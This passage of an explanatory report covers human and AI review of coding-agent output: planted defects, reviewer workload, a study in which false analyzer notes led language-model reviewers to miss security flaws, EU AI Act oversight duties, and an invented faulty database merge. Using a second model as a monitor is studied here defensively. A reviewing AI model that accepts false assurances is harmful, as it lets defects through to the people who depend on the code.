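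Planted errors also let a team estimate the share of defects its reviewers catch, which ordinary reviews can't show. Suppose a team plants 20 defects in a month and reviewers find eight of them, or 40%. If they also find six real defects, the real total is probably about 6 / 0.4 = 15, so about nine got through. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted defects, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If the planted defects are easier to find than the real ones, the team will also underestimate how many real defects got through. Planting defects means that reviewers spend time on code nobody wants, and someone might forget to take a planted defect out.

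Limiting how much one person reviews addresses a shortage of time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and 55% had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes. A quota of forty approvals a day, at 12 minutes each, would fill eight hours. Without a limit, tired reviewers skim, and some changes get less scrutiny without anyone having openly decided that they should. A company that sets a limit has to decide whether to make fewer changes, hire more reviewers or check low-risk changes lightly.

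More time can make human review very effective. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues recount in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) that Michael Fagan's formal inspections in the 1970s found up to 80% of errors before testing. Those inspections used trained moderators, checklists and face-to-face meetings, which few companies would pay for on every change an agent makes. The harm from haste is less clear. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists' work in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

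In a blame-free incident record, the team records the tool's error as an error and states its cause. For the customer records, the team would list the agent's assumption about e-mail addresses and the missing test, so it would know what to fix. If the team called the incident "user error", it would only talk to the developer, and if it said "it's just a tool", it would do nothing. People are also more likely to report a near miss if they don't expect to be punished.

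Jarmak recommends tracing each failure back to the first thing that went wrong and having a named person approve that judgement before the team acts on it. This requires records that many teams lack. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did.

### A second model as reviewer

A company could also use a second model to review the first one's work. The second model would not get bored, but it might accept another program's output as readily as people do. Liu and Gao tested this possibility in *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026).

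Researchers gave language models C or C++ functions, each in two versions, one with a real security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The models also received notes that appeared to come from an analysis program. Some notes were true, while others falsely said that a missing safety check was present or that an existing check was missing. Reading the function was enough to disprove the false notes. The study covers 916 pairs of functions and eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies.

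The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same code. But it correctly cleared more repaired functions after false alarms (79%) than after true notes (67%), apparently because the alarm made it look for the check. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced detection for four, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

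The models could usually have caught the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to check the notes against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and almost the same share of the false alarms. A claim that something is present gives a reason to skip the search that a claim of its absence would prompt. Skipping that search resembles an omission error in people.

The researchers then tried several ways to reduce this deference in deepseek-chat. The table shows how each affected the share of flaws found despite false assurances.

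| Change | Effect | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | 64% to 82% | No. On new code it rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant |
| Require a quotation from the code first | Up 11 points | Not significant |
| Print the relevant line beside the note | None | Not tested further |
| Judge the code before seeing the notes | Up 5 points | Not tested further |
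| Check each note separately, then show which ones the code contradicts | 54% to 66% | Yes, in a test planned in advance |

Separate checking raised the figure from 78% to 84% for a second model, but the increase was not significant. Separate checking also doubles the number of requests to the model. Deciding first, the remedy with the best evidence in people, did little to protect the model from false assurances, although it helped the model use true notes.

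An agent's summary that "the duplicates are merged and all tests pass" is an assurance. If these results carry over, a company should give its reviewing model the code and documentation, and ask it in a separate step whether each claim in the summary holds. This is an extrapolation, because Liu and Gao tested isolated functions and did not include any of the leading American models.

The developer may also check the code less carefully once a second model has approved it. Suppose the developer alone would catch 40% of silent defects and the second model catches 30%, independently. Together they would miss 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. But if the developer trusts the second model and catches only 10%, the two together miss 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, slightly more than the 60% the developer would miss alone. Two models that tend to miss the same defects would do worse still. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in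 which reviewers with AI help reported more minor problems but no more serious defects.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much.

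Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since many of Skitka's and Manzey's students followed an aid's mistakes despite a warning. The evidence better supports the article's requirement for effective design, including suitable interfaces. The article does not specify whether a provider should meet that requirement with a preview, a forced decision or something else.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets credit, and safety components of critical infrastructure, but not coding assistants. The law classifies a system largely by its intended use, so an ordinary assistant probably falls outside Article 14 even if it can delete a company's database. Article 14 could apply if a company used the assistant to evaluate its developers or as a safety component in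 a power grid. When developers use an assistant to build a high-risk product, the duties apply to the product.

The duties are also not yet in force. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Other laws would still require the mail-order company to protect its customers' data, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

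### The customer records again

Several of these measures could have caught the faulty merge before it reached the live database. The times in the table are rough estimates for this invented case.

| Measure | Would it have caught the fault? | Developer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Write down beforehand what makes two records the same customer | Perhaps | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Have the agent state its assumption and link to the documentation | Probably | 1 to 2 minutes |
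| Highlight code the model was unsure of | Probably not | Under a minute |
| Run the merge on a copy of the data and list merged customers with different first names | Almost certainly | 10 minutes |
| Ask a second model to check the code against the documentation | Probably | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Give a second model only the agent's summary | Probably not | 1 minute |

Writing down a definition first would have helped a developer who thought of names and postal addresses, but not one who also assumed that an e-mail address was enough. The trial run doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the problem in advance. Some differences in the list, such as "Liz" and "Elizabeth", would have been harmless, but a few dozen couples at the top would have been hard to miss.

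Ten minutes is a lot to spend on a trial run of a routine change, but it is worth spending on a merge like this one. If 2% of such merges contain a serious error, a trial run finds nine-tenths of those errors, and each missed error takes 100 hours to fix, a trial run saves an average of 1.8 hours of repair work per merge. If the company had ranked changes by risk and reversibility, it would have known that this merge deserved a trial run. Keeping the original records for a month would have let the company separate the couples again without losing four days of orders, though it would not have caught the fault.

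Planted errors or a lighter workload might have made the developer read more closely that day. An incident record would have come too late to help these customers, but it might prevent a similar fault in the future.

Other measures would only have shifted blame to the developer. The company could have added a notice that AI makes mistakes, a second "Are you sure?" button or a box to tick beside "I have reviewed this change". A developer who was ready to approve the merge would have clicked through all of them in a few seconds. At the meeting four days later, the company would have had better proof that the developer was responsible, but it would still have had several hundred pairs of customers to untangle.
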